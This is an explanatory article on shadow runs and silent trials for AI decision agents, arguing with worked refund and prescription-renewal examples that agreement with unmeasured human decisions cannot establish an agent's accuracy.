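# Comparing AI decisions with a human baseline that was never measured

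## Shadow runs and the assumption behind them

In a shadow run, an AI system records the decision it would have made on each of a set of real cases, past or current, while people continue to make the decisions that are acted on. The system is usually an agent, which here means an AI system that makes or proposes decisions people used to make, such as whether to pay a refund or renew a prescription. After the run, the organisation compares the agent's decisions with the human ones and decides how much authority, if any, to give the agent.

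Engineers call the practice shadow mode. Hospitals call it a silent trial, which *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines as building an AI system into the working systems it will eventually serve, without letting it affect patient care. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to releasing automated workflows in steps, uses "shadow evaluation" differently, to mean checking that a workflow's changes go through properly on a safe target. Its separate "staged" mode, which shows what the workflow would do, is closer to a shadow run in the sense used here.

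### Why organisations start silently

Models that do well on old test data often do worse on live cases. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling caused by a blockage, in infants. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients with the condition above those without it, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The team found that the live data differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. Clinicians could not see the model's predictions, so its failure did not affect any infant's care.

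*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for smaller companies adopting AI agents, calls shadow mode the plan's most important discipline. It says the run should reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and correction work that employees do unnoticed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, adds privacy leaks and inputs unlike those the agent was built for.

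A shadow run can expose most of these faults whether or not the people's decisions were good. A broken database connection, for example, is a fault no matter who was right about the refund. The difficulty starts when the organisation also wants to use the run to show that the agent decides well.

### The shadow run as a gate

Many deployment plans now require a system to pass a shadow run before it gets any power to act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the shadow run after offline tests and simulations and before a "canary" release, in which the system controls a small part of the live work. The Royal College of Radiologists (2024) includes a shadow-mode test among its steps for deploying AI in British radiology. One NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, followed that guidance. The evaluators hid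 the AI's outputs from radiologists and clinicians, and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the formal safety case.

The standard for passing is much less settled. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and identified 75, published between 2015 and 2025, that described silent evaluations. It found no formal guidelines for running one. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a statement on the same review, the measures of effectiveness also varied hugely.

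When an agent takes over a decision that people used to make, the obvious baseline is the decisions people made. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording work that people and agents share, has a shadow mode in which the software only records the agent's output and a trial mode in which a person reviews all of it. A person must still sign off on promoting an agent, and the suggested evidence includes how often people overrode or rejected its work, along with policy violations, incidents and cost.

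The most closely watched gate of this kind is in Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three stages of review. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the fact, and then they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Like a shadow run, the first phase measures agreement with physicians. One of its benchmarks is the "physician concordance rate", the share of cases on which the AI and the reviewing physician agree. Unlike in a shadow run, the physician sees the AI's proposal and patients receive the renewals that pass.

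Doctronic's proposal also used agreement with clinicians to justify starting the pilot. It cited *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025), a study co-written by both of the company's founders. Across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Utah has since widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI beside Doctronic's.

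### From agreement to accuracy

An invented example makes the reasoning easier to inspect. A retailer has 10,000 past refund claims, of which its clerks approved 9,000 (90%) and denied 1,000. It runs an agent over the same claims without showing it the clerks' decisions. The agent and the clerks agree on 9,200 claims, so the agreement rate is 92% and the disagreement rate is 8%. A manager looking at those figures will probably reason like this:

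1. The agent made the same decision as the clerks on 92% of the claims.
2. The clerks' decisions were right.
3. So the agent was right on 92% of the claims.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is a simple count. Nobody tested the second premise, that the clerks' decisions were all correct. Someone assumed it by using the column of past decisions as an answer key. Few managers would claim, if asked, that their clerks never make mistakes. The assumption also means that an agent can at best tie with the clerks, so a retailer hoping for better decisions cannot detect them with this test.

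Even if the clerks were mostly right, the conclusion does not follow, because the agent's true accuracy may be higher or lower than 92%, depending on which claims the clerks got wrong.

To call a decision wrong, we need a reference standard, which is whatever settles the right answer. For a refund, it might be a later fact (the courier's record shows that the parcel arrived), a written rule (no refunds after 30 days) or the judgement of a panel of experienced reviewers. The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong by that standard. A false approval is a decision to pay a claim that the retailer should have denied, and a false denial is a decision to refuse a claim that it should have paid. The human baseline is how well people do the same task, including how often they make each of these errors. The retailer has 10,000 decisions but no reference standard, so it cannot work out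 an error rate for the clerks or the agent.

Some shadow runs avoid the problem because the right answer becomes known later, which seldom happens with refund claims. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent deployment at GOSH, a London children's hospital, in the first half of 2024. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers scored its predictions against how long the patients actually stayed.

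Other schemes build the second premise into the test. In *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025), a person decides each case in the shadow phase without seeing the AI's decision, a sensible precaution that stops the one from swaying the other. Whenever the two differ, the procedure labels the task "human-required". The score is then

α = (total tasks − human-required tasks) / total tasks

and a system that falls below its target goes back for re-engineering. The refund agent would score (10,000 − 800) / 10,000 = 0.92. At no point in the shadow phase does anyone ask who was right on the 800. An agent that reproduced every one of the clerks' mistakes would score a perfect 1.

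*READY or Not* (2026) instead requires the organisation to specify how it will evaluate the workflow and how reliable the result must be. Its procedure then tests the agent, together with its human oversight, on held-out cases. Someone therefore has to write down what counts as a right answer, but if that is "whatever the clerk decided", the test again assumes that the clerk was right.

The early results from Utah show how much an agreement rate can depend on whose decision serves as the answer key. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew during the first five months. In the remaining cases they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the request. Counting every renewal that either physician found appropriate raised the figure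 to 97%, with the same agent and the same cases. An "either physician" rule can only raise the figure, and in most of the disputed cases the second physician disagreed with the first.

The American College of Physicians (2026) objected to this inference in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board, writing that concordance rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for evaluations of whether the system misses clinically significant issues and wrongly approves or denies refills. These are the right things to measure, but it asked for them only for the AI. Without the same figures for physicians, the evaluations would show how often the AI errs but not whether patients had been better off before.

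### Why the human error rate is missing

A claims system stores the claim, the decision, the date and perhaps the clerk's name. It seldom records whether the decision was correct, because the retailer never needed that information to pay or refuse a claim.

The corrections that do arrive come through complaints and appeals, which expose wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. Many customers who were wrongly refused will give up, and those who were wrongly paid have every reason to keep quiet. In the refund example, the clerks approved nine claims in ten, so most of their decisions are ones that no customer will ever dispute. They could have made many false approvals and still received few complaints.

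The retailer could go back and check the clerks' decisions. At ten minutes a claim, redoing all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, and the reviewers would need to know the refund policy at least as well as the clerks do. Checking a sample would take far less time. Even so, the retailer may not welcome the results, because a supervisor gains little from learning that the team is often wrong, and any false denials found would identify customers to whom the company owes money.

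Prescription renewals have the same gap. The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the regulator, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, says that in ordinary primary care a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests with limited individual review, but it concedes that precise national data on the depth of that review are limited. The agreement with Doctronic requires monthly reports on requests accepted and denied, agreement rates and complaints, and it requires the company to report any harm it learns of. It doesn't require a matching count of errors in ordinary renewals, so the pilot will produce a detailed record only for the AI side of the comparison.

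### Wrong in either direction

When nobody has measured the human error rate, people guess it, and a wrong guess can lead them to reject a good agent or accept a bad one.

Suppose that qualified reviewers took a fresh look at the retailer's 800 disagreements and found the agent right on 600 of them. The agent would be making 400 fewer mistakes than the clerks. Its autonomy coefficient would still be 0.92, and with a target of 0.95 it would go back to the engineers, who could raise its score by training it to repeat the clerks' errors. Doctronic's own evidence shows a milder version of this problem. In the 500-visit study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. That does not prove the clinicians wrong each time, but a rule that treats every mismatch as the AI's mistake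 would have counted all of those cases as AI errors.

Deferring to people can also make an agent less careful when its caution was right. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians called 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and that Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, responded that the company can tune the system to approve more. We can't tell from the physicians' judgment alone whether it should, or whether the AI was stopping at warning signs that a hurried reviewer overlooks.

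The opposite guess is that people are bad at the job. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* relays two remarks that Oskowitz made to Politico: that the system checks more things than a doctor usually would at an appointment, and that it is "infinitely safer" than a human one. The first remark describes procedure, while the second compares two rates of harm, neither of which the article gives. A manager at the retailer might make the same guess after remembering a clerk who refunded the same television three times, and assume that all 800 disagreements are clerks' errors that the agent caught. The incident did happen, but it doesn't show how often clerks make such mistakes. If the agent was in fact wrong on 700 of the disagreements, the retailer is about to install a system that makes 600 more mistakes than its clerks did.

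The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is far more careful than that. In its memorandum, the Office notes that the pilot excludes many riskier drugs and accepts that comparisons with emergency departments and pharmacists are not a complete defence of the AI. It still judges the difference in safety between AI and conventional renewals to be modest, partly because conventional renewals get so little scrutiny. But the lack of scrutiny doesn't show how often clinicians are wrong. Clinicians who skim the queue may still catch the dangerous renewals, in which case conventional renewals are safer than the memorandum suggests. If they miss many, the AI's agreement with them is weak evidence that it is safe.

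## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

For yes-or-no decisions, a little arithmetic shows exactly how much the meaning of an agreement rate depends on the human error rate.

### Four kinds of case

If someone knew the right decision on each of the retailer's 10,000 refund claims, every claim would belong in one cell of this table, where a, p and s are shares of all the claims.

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
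|---|---|---|
| Agent right | they agree, no error | they disagree, only the clerk errs (p) |
| Agent wrong | they disagree, only the agent errs (a) | they agree, a shared error (s) |

When the AI and the person disagree about whether to approve a claim, exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore d = a + p, where a is the share of claims that only the AI gets wrong and p is the share that only the person gets wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong, and the retailer cannot tell which from its records.

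The clerks' error rate is h = p + s, and the agent's is e = a + s. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared errors:

e − h = a − p

The agent is more accurate than the clerks if the claims that only the clerks got wrong outnumber those that only the agent got wrong. Since a and p add up to d, the two error rates cannot differ by more than d. *Noise in Classification* (2020) uses the same limit to compare a classifier with the best possible one, and notes that it holds for any pattern of errors.

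The shadow run therefore shows that, on these claims, the agent's error rate is within 8 percentage points of the clerks'. Doctronic's 99.2% match on treatment plans gives a tighter bound. If matching plans are equally right, the AI was wrong at most 0.8 percentage points more often than the clinicians in those 500 visits. That is useful to anyone who already trusts the clinicians, but it doesn't show how often the clinicians were wrong.

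### The range of possible error rates

Because a = d − p, the agent's error rate can also be written as

e = h + d − 2p

The retailer knows that d is 8%. For any given h, the rest depends on p, the share of claims that only the clerks got wrong. The worst case for the agent is p = 0, where it loses every disagreement and also repeats every clerk error, so that e = d + h. The best case is the largest possible p. That cannot exceed d, because these claims are all disagreements, or h, because they are all clerk errors. Putting in the smaller of the two gives the lower limit:

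|d − h| ≤ e ≤ d + h

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The upper limit assumes that d and h total at most 100%, which is true of any process worth automating.

| Clerks' error rate (h) | Agent's error rate (e), with d = 8% | Can the agent be better? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% to 10% | No |
| 4% | 4% to 12% | No, it can only tie |
| 8% | 0% to 16% | Yes |
| 15% | 7% to 23% | Yes |

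If the clerks are wrong on 8% of claims, a 92% agreement rate is consistent with an agent that makes no errors and with one that gets 1,600 claims wrong. Running the agent on ten times as many claims would measure the agreement rate more precisely but leave the range of possible error rates about as wide.

The table also shows that the agent beats the clerks only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements, so p must exceed d/2. The clerks are wrong in every disagreement where the agent is right, so their error rate h must exceed d/2 as well. In the refund example, that means more than 4%, or 400 claims. A retailer with good evidence that its clerks make fewer than 400 mistakes can conclude that the agent is worse without reviewing any disagreements. A higher number of mistakes makes it possible, but not certain, that the agent is better. The evidence about h has to come from outside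 the shadow run, for instance from several clerks' decisions on the same claims or from a review of a sample.

Medical statisticians often face this problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that makes mistakes. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible limits on the new test's accuracy, separately for people who have the disease and people who don't. In one of the paper's examples, the older test is right 90% of the time in both groups, and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test may then be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time, the same range the formula above gives for d = h = 10%.

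### Whether agreement flatters the agent

The manager in the earlier example concluded that the agent was right on 92% of the claims. Whether that is too generous or too harsh depends on one comparison. Subtracting d = a + p from e = a + s gives

e − d = s − p

On the right, s counts the clerk errors that the agent repeated, and p counts those it avoided. The agent's true accuracy is above 92% if it repeated fewer than half of the clerks' errors, and below 92% if it repeated more than half.

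In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) assume that where the human label is wrong, a model is more likely to give the right answer than to give the same wrong one. They prove that, under this assumption, agreement is a lower bound on the model's accuracy. They checked the assumption by asking ten annotators to name the most common colour or shape in 100 generated images. Where the human answer for the shape was wrong, a weak model was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%. But the models had learned from other generated images and not from these annotators, which removes one obvious reason to repeat their mistakes. They recommend testing the assumption on a small set of cases with known answers.

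Obradović considers the opposite assumption, a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the older test errs, the new one is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. In the example above, this assumption lowers the new test's best possible accuracy from 100% to 90%, which is no better than the older test's.

The assumption is realistic for rapid Covid tests. Regulators required manufacturers to compare them with laboratory PCR tests, but if an infected person's swab picks up no virus, both tests will usually miss the infection. In the final results of the study behind the BinaxNOW test's emergency authorisation, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. Obradović estimates that if PCR misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

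An AI refund agent could make some of the same errors as clerks because both read the same claim. A doctored photograph may fool both, and an outdated copy of the refund policy will mislead both.

Using a second AI system as the answer key doesn't remove the problem, because both systems can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one model had confidently given a wrong grade. Language models asked to grade the same cases repeated the wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. The 96% rate is not typical, because these were the model's most confident errors and human raters had disagreed on many of them. Across all the model's errors on the seven rating-scale datasets, the language models repeated the wrong answer 8.6 to 34.2 percentage points more often than expected.

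### A perfect agent and a perfect copy

An agent that never errs disagrees with the clerks exactly when they are wrong, so its agreement rate is 1 − h, where h is the clerks' error rate. An agent that reproduces every clerk decision, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

Suppose the clerks are wrong on 1,500 of the 10,000 claims. An agent that copies their decisions scores 100% and makes the same 1,500 mistakes. The retailer's actual agent scores 92% and makes at least 700 mistakes. A perfect agent scores 85%, so a retailer that chose by agreement rate would rank it last. A perfect agent fails any pass mark above 1 − h, where h is the clerks' error rate. An organisation that has never measured h cannot know whether its pass mark is too high for a perfect agent to pass.

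A low agreement rate is just as hard to interpret. According to statistical guidance on diagnostic tests from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, a new test will agree poorly with an imperfect older test if the new one is better, but also if the older test is fairly accurate and the new one is bad. The FDA says that no statistical method can tell these two situations apart.

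A similar ceiling applies when people mark the agent's decisions as right or wrong instead of making their own. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula:

observed score = (share of right decisions that reviewers pass × true accuracy) + (share of wrong decisions that reviewers pass × (1 − true accuracy))

If an agent is right 99% of the time, and reviewers pass 95% of its right decisions and 30% of its wrong ones, the observed agreement rate is about 94%. Most of the apparent errors are right decisions that the reviewers rejected. The retailer could solve the formula for the agent's true accuracy if it knew both of the reviewers' rates, but it knows only the observed agreement rate.

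The reward for imitation matters most when the agent learns from past decisions, because training then pushes it to predict what a clerk would do. It won't necessarily copy every mistake. Suppose hurried clerks wrongly deny one in five claims for lost parcels, and nothing in a claim predicts which ones. The best prediction for each claim is "approve", so an agent that learns this will be right every time but agree with the clerks on only 80% of claims. Now suppose the clerks misunderstand a rule and wrongly deny 70% of claims for opened goods. The best prediction is then "deny", so the agent will be wrong on all of these claims, making it worse than the clerks.

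*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives general conditions under which the best rule for predicting flawed labels is also the best rule for predicting the truth. People have seen the benefit in practice for decades. Xu and colleagues cite work from 1970 in which simple models built to mimic experts' predictions were more accurate than the experts.

Showing past decisions to an agent in its prompt can also encourage copying. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told two language models that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value, and the models then favoured that currency. They did so even when the reported choices revealed no preference, such as choosing 28 units of one currency over 26 of the other. The models copied less when copying cost them money, but they did not stop.

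In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and described it as a bias. The model weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains without the abstract, and 1.79 times as heavily with it. The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents, because the study's models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, are now old and choosing between lotteries is very different from judging refunds. Still, a retailer that fills its agent's prompt with clerks' past decisions should not take the resulting rise in agreement as proof of better decisions.

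### Agreement by chance

The clerks approved 90% of the claims, so a program that approves every claim would agree with them 90% of the time. The retailer's agent agrees with them 92% of the time, only two points more.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the usual correction. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both parties kept their overall approval rates but handed out their decisions at random:

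κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the agent also approved 9,000 claims, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. For the program that approves everything, observed and expected agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

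Real evaluations show the same gap between the agreement rate and kappa. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a language model and two people separately labelled the errors in records of AI agents' work. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of decisions (kappa 0.54), and the two people agreed with each other on 86.8% (kappa 0.47).

Like the plain agreement rate, kappa combines agreement on approvals and agreement on denials into one number. Suppose the clerks approved 9,000 of 10,000 claims, and the agent also approved 9,000 but disagreed with them on 800. The agent must have approved 8,600 of the 9,000 claims they approved (96%) but denied only 600 of the 1,000 they denied (60%). The FDA therefore discourages manufacturers from reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, and asks for the two percentages separately. In one of its examples, two new tests each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572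 people, but one matches 67.8% of the older test's positive results and the other matches 97.6%.

The agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. In another FDA example, the share of people with the disease falls from 23% to 7% and neither test's performance changes, yet overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%. A retailer's agreement rate could rise after Christmas just because more of the claims were easy.

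None of these corrections accounts for human error, because they use only the agent's and the clerks' decisions. Swapping the two parties leaves kappa unchanged, so it would be 0.56 whether the clerks were perfect and the agent made 800 mistakes or the reverse. The agent that copies every clerk error has a kappa of 1.

### What settling the disagreements adds

To find out who was right, the retailer can send the 800 disagreements to adjudication, a fresh review by qualified people. If the reviewers side with the agent on 600, as in the earlier example, and make no mistakes, the agent was right on 400 more claims than the clerk, whatever the truth about the other 9,200. The agent and the clerk made the same decisions on those 9,200, so the retailer gains or loses the same amount on them with either one, and they cannot affect the ranking. They still cannot affect it if some errors cost more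 than others, as long as the retailer adds up the cost of each claim.

The two error rates remain unknown. If all 9,200 agreements were right, the agent's error rate is 2% and the clerks' is 6%, and switching to the agent would remove two thirds of the errors. If 2,000 of the agreements were shared errors, the rates are 22% and 26%. The agent is still better, but switching to it would leave the retailer with the 2,000 shared errors, far more than the 400 it would remove.

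The FDA's guidance gives an example of this. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people. When the other nine cases are resolved, the new test turns out to be right on eight and the older test on one, so the older test looks eight times as error-prone. But both tests were also wrong on 7 of the 211 people they agreed on, so the new test made 8 errors in total and the older test made 15. The older test made seven more errors by either count, but the ratio falls from eight to less than two.

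The FDA also warns against treating the settled cases as corrections and then recalculating agreement. In the example, this raises the new test's score to 99.5%, although the test was right only 96.4% of the time. Recalculating this way can never lower the score, and the FDA notes that even settling the cases by coin flip would raise it.

Reviewing only the disagreements saves a lot of work when one side's error rates are already known. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) compared an old and a new model that screen heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts reviewed only those. The researchers combined the results with the old model's known error rates and the expected share of recordings with fibrillation to estimate that the new model correctly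 cleared 87.5% of the recordings without it. A full review of 1,372 other recordings gave 88.9%.

In that full review, however, the old model correctly cleared 81.4% of such recordings, compared with 72.7% when the team first tested it. Even a measured baseline can be quite inaccurate for new cases, and the retailer has no measured baseline for its clerks.

Disagreements are also not enough to rank two systems if the retailer judges performance by something other than errors or costs added up claim by claim. One common alternative is the F1 score, which suits searches for rare cases such as fraud. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of real cases. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of which are real cases. System A flags three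 items that system B does not, and only one of those three is a real case. Both systems flag three other items and pass over the remaining four.

B is more accurate no matter where the other three real cases are. But A has the higher F1 score, 0.20 against 0, if they are among the items that both systems passed over, while B has the higher score, 0.86 against 0.80, if they are the three that both flagged. Choosing between two systems need not take many labels. In 3,200 comparisons on sets of 500 items, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues needed about 55 labels on average to settle the disagreements, and about 20 more from items on which the systems agreed to guarantee a choice within 0.01 of the best F1 score.

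Confidence can also matter, for example if the retailer plans to let the agent decide only the claims it is surest about. Two versions of an agent might make identical decisions but be confident about different ones, and the better version is the one whose errors are among the decisions it is least sure about. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, ran 108 comparisons on nine datasets. In every comparison, finding the correct answers for the cases where the two models disagreed was enough to pick the more accurate model, but not to pick the better one on a measure that takes confidence into account.

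A retailer might instead care most about whichever group of customers has the highest error rate. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) shows that disagreements are not enough to compare the agent and the clerks on this measure either. Suppose that among new customers the agent alone is wrong on 5% of claims and the clerks alone on 2%, while among returning customers the figures are 1% and 6%. If they share no errors, the agent does better, with a worst-group error rate of 5% against the clerks' 6%. If they also share errors on 10% of new customers' claims, the clerks do better, because the worst-group rates become 15% for the agent and 12% for the clerks.

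### Decisions with more than two options

If the retailer also offers partial refunds, the agent and the clerk can disagree and both be wrong, for example when one pays in full, the other pays nothing and the right answer was half. The limits on the agent's error rate and the d/2 rule still hold. Cases where both are wrong add equally to the two error rates, so reviewing the disagreements still shows whether the agent or the clerks are more accurate. But reviewers must be free to answer "neither", or they will have to mark a wrong decision as right. Comparing costs takes more care, because an error rate counts a £5 mistake and a £500 mistake equally.

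Agreement becomes somewhat better evidence as the number of options grows. On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are both wrong always agree. With five options, if both are wrong and each is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong answers, independently of the other, they agree only a quarter of the time. Shared errors still occur. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* tested two AI models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro, on 321 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models gave the same answer to 257, and 13 of those shared answers were wrong. An examiner who checked only the 64 questions where the models disagreed would have missed all 13.

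## What counts as a human error, and whose performance is the baseline

Before checking any claims, the retailer has to decide what makes a decision wrong and whose decisions to count. Either choice can change the measured error rate enough to reverse the ranking of the clerks and the agent.

### Three kinds of reference standard

A lender can judge a loan by whether the borrower later repaid it. A benefits office can judge a payment by whether the claimant was eligible under the rules. A social media company often has to rely on a panel's judgement, because no later event will show whether a post broke its harassment policy.

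The same decision can be an error under one of these standards and correct under another. Suppose a customer reports that a parcel never arrived, for the fourth time in a year. The courier has recorded no delivery after 14 days, so the clerk pays, as the retailer's rule requires. A month later, the courier learns that its driver left the parcel with a neighbour, who handed it over the same evening. The clerk was right under the rule but made a false approval judged by the later fact. A panel of reviewers might disagree with each other, because some would have asked questions about a fourth missing parcel.

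### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

Outcomes are hard to argue with, but they depend partly on luck. Suppose a lender makes money as long as fewer than 10% of its borrowers default, and it lends to 1,000 people who each have a 5% chance of defaulting. About 50 won't repay. Judged by repayment, the lender was wrong about 5% of the time, although every loan was a good bet. No loan officer or AI agent with the same information could have picked out those 50 borrowers. Luck can also hide bad judgement, as when an officer lends recklessly and the borrower happens to repay.

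Luck matters less when comparing the agent with the loan officers, because if both approve a borrower who then defaults, the default counts equally against both. Where their decisions differ, luck can favour either side, and it evens out only over many cases. The comparison also depends on knowing outcomes, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An organisation that wants to judge individual decisions, perhaps to retrain a clerk, should ask whether the decision was sound given what the clerk knew at the time, which takes a rule or a panel to determine.

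### Ambiguous rules

Judging clerks by whether they followed a rule takes luck out of the verdict, because the verdict doesn't depend on what happens later. But people apply the same wording differently. Suppose the retailer refuses refunds on goods that "show signs of use". An auditor might try to make this objective by asking factual questions instead, such as whether the seal is broken or the surface is scratched, and counting any "yes" as a breach.

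Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same results as asking people about the rule directly. They invented four simple codes covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each code. For every item, 20 people who hadn't seen the code said whether each feature was present. If a person said yes to any feature, the researchers recorded that person's judgment as a violation. Another 20 people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

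People found more violations under all four codes when they answered factual questions, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals that people disagreed about most.

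The gap remained even when Balagopalan and colleagues told people what the facts were for, such as judging whether clothes would suit an office or school. Whether people judged the rule before or after identifying the facts made no significant difference either. The researchers suggest instead that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation, because a wrong accusation can hurt someone. They leave open which way of judging is correct. Their participants were crowd workers applying invented rules, so the gap may be smaller among trained claims auditors.

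If auditors behave similarly, the wording of their question could change how many errors they count. The clerks denied 1,000 claims. Suppose auditors who work through factual questions conclude that 1,800 claims broke the policy, while auditors who consider the rule directly conclude that 1,000 did. If 1,800 is correct, the clerks made at least 800 false approvals, an error rate of at least 8%, but they may have made no errors if 1,000 is correct.

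The wording can also favour the agent. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on both sets of answers and tested them against people's direct judgements of the rule. The models trained on the factual answers wrongly reported more violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 20 to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. A refund agent that works through a checklist will probably be stricter than the clerks for the same reason. Auditors will then tend to side with the agent if they use the same checklist and with the clerks if they consider the rule directly.

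### Split panels

If five reviewers judge each claim, they will sometimes split three to two. The retailer can use the majority's answer, but on those claims a right decision becomes an error if one reviewer in the majority changes their mind.

Suppose the reviewers are unanimous on 9,000 claims and split three to two on the other 1,000. The clerks contradict the panel on 270 of the unanimous claims. On the split claims, they side with the majority 60% of the time, as often as the reviewers do. Counting every departure from the majority as an error gives 270 + 400 = 670 errors, or 6.7%. The error rate on the unanimous claims alone is 3%. The retailer should report the split claims separately, because a clerk who disagreed with the majority on one of them did no worse than two of the five reviewers.

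It could also give each decision credit for the share of reviewers who support it. The best possible clerk would then score 96%, earning 1 point on each of the 9,000 unanimous claims and 0.6 on each of the rest. Anyone who uses this score should compare the clerks and the agent with 96%, not 100%.

Some disagreement among reviewers is noise, meaning unwanted variation between decisions on the same case. Some reflects differences of opinion about what the policy should forbid, and more training won't necessarily remove those.

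An answer key with one official answer per question hides these splits. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked 117 people to judge 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks. The benchmarks test skills such as moral reasoning and spotting irony. On average, people's judgements matched the official answers 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. One such remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

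Measured against those answer keys, the human error rate is about 30%, although some of the errors are probably in the keys. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full spread of human answers. That suits their purpose of testing whether AI systems respond as people do, but a retailer has to decide whether to pay or refuse each claim.

### Whose performance counts

Suppose the retailer chooses a reference standard and finds that its clerks' average error rate is 8%, while the best clerk's is 3%. An agent with a 5% error rate is better than the average clerk and worse than the best one.

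The right baseline depends on who would decide the claims if the agent didn't. If the agent would take over the whole queue, the baseline is the clerks' average performance, weighted by the number of claims each clerk handles. If the retailer could send its most valuable claims to the best clerk, the agent should have to beat that clerk on those claims. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) similarly advises researchers to consider whether they want to compare an algorithm with novices, experts or a mixture.

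The best clerk's record may also owe something to luck. If ten clerks all have a true error rate of 8% and an auditor checks 50 claims from each, there is a 58% chance that at least one clerk's sample will contain no more than one mistake, an apparent error rate of 2% or less. The retailer should check a fresh set of that clerk's claims before treating the figure as a standard for anyone else.

Another standard, which employers often have in mind, is what a careful employee would do. Courts judge negligence by a similar standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular tasks at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models were graded by the standards the group expects of human work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good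 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two named in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

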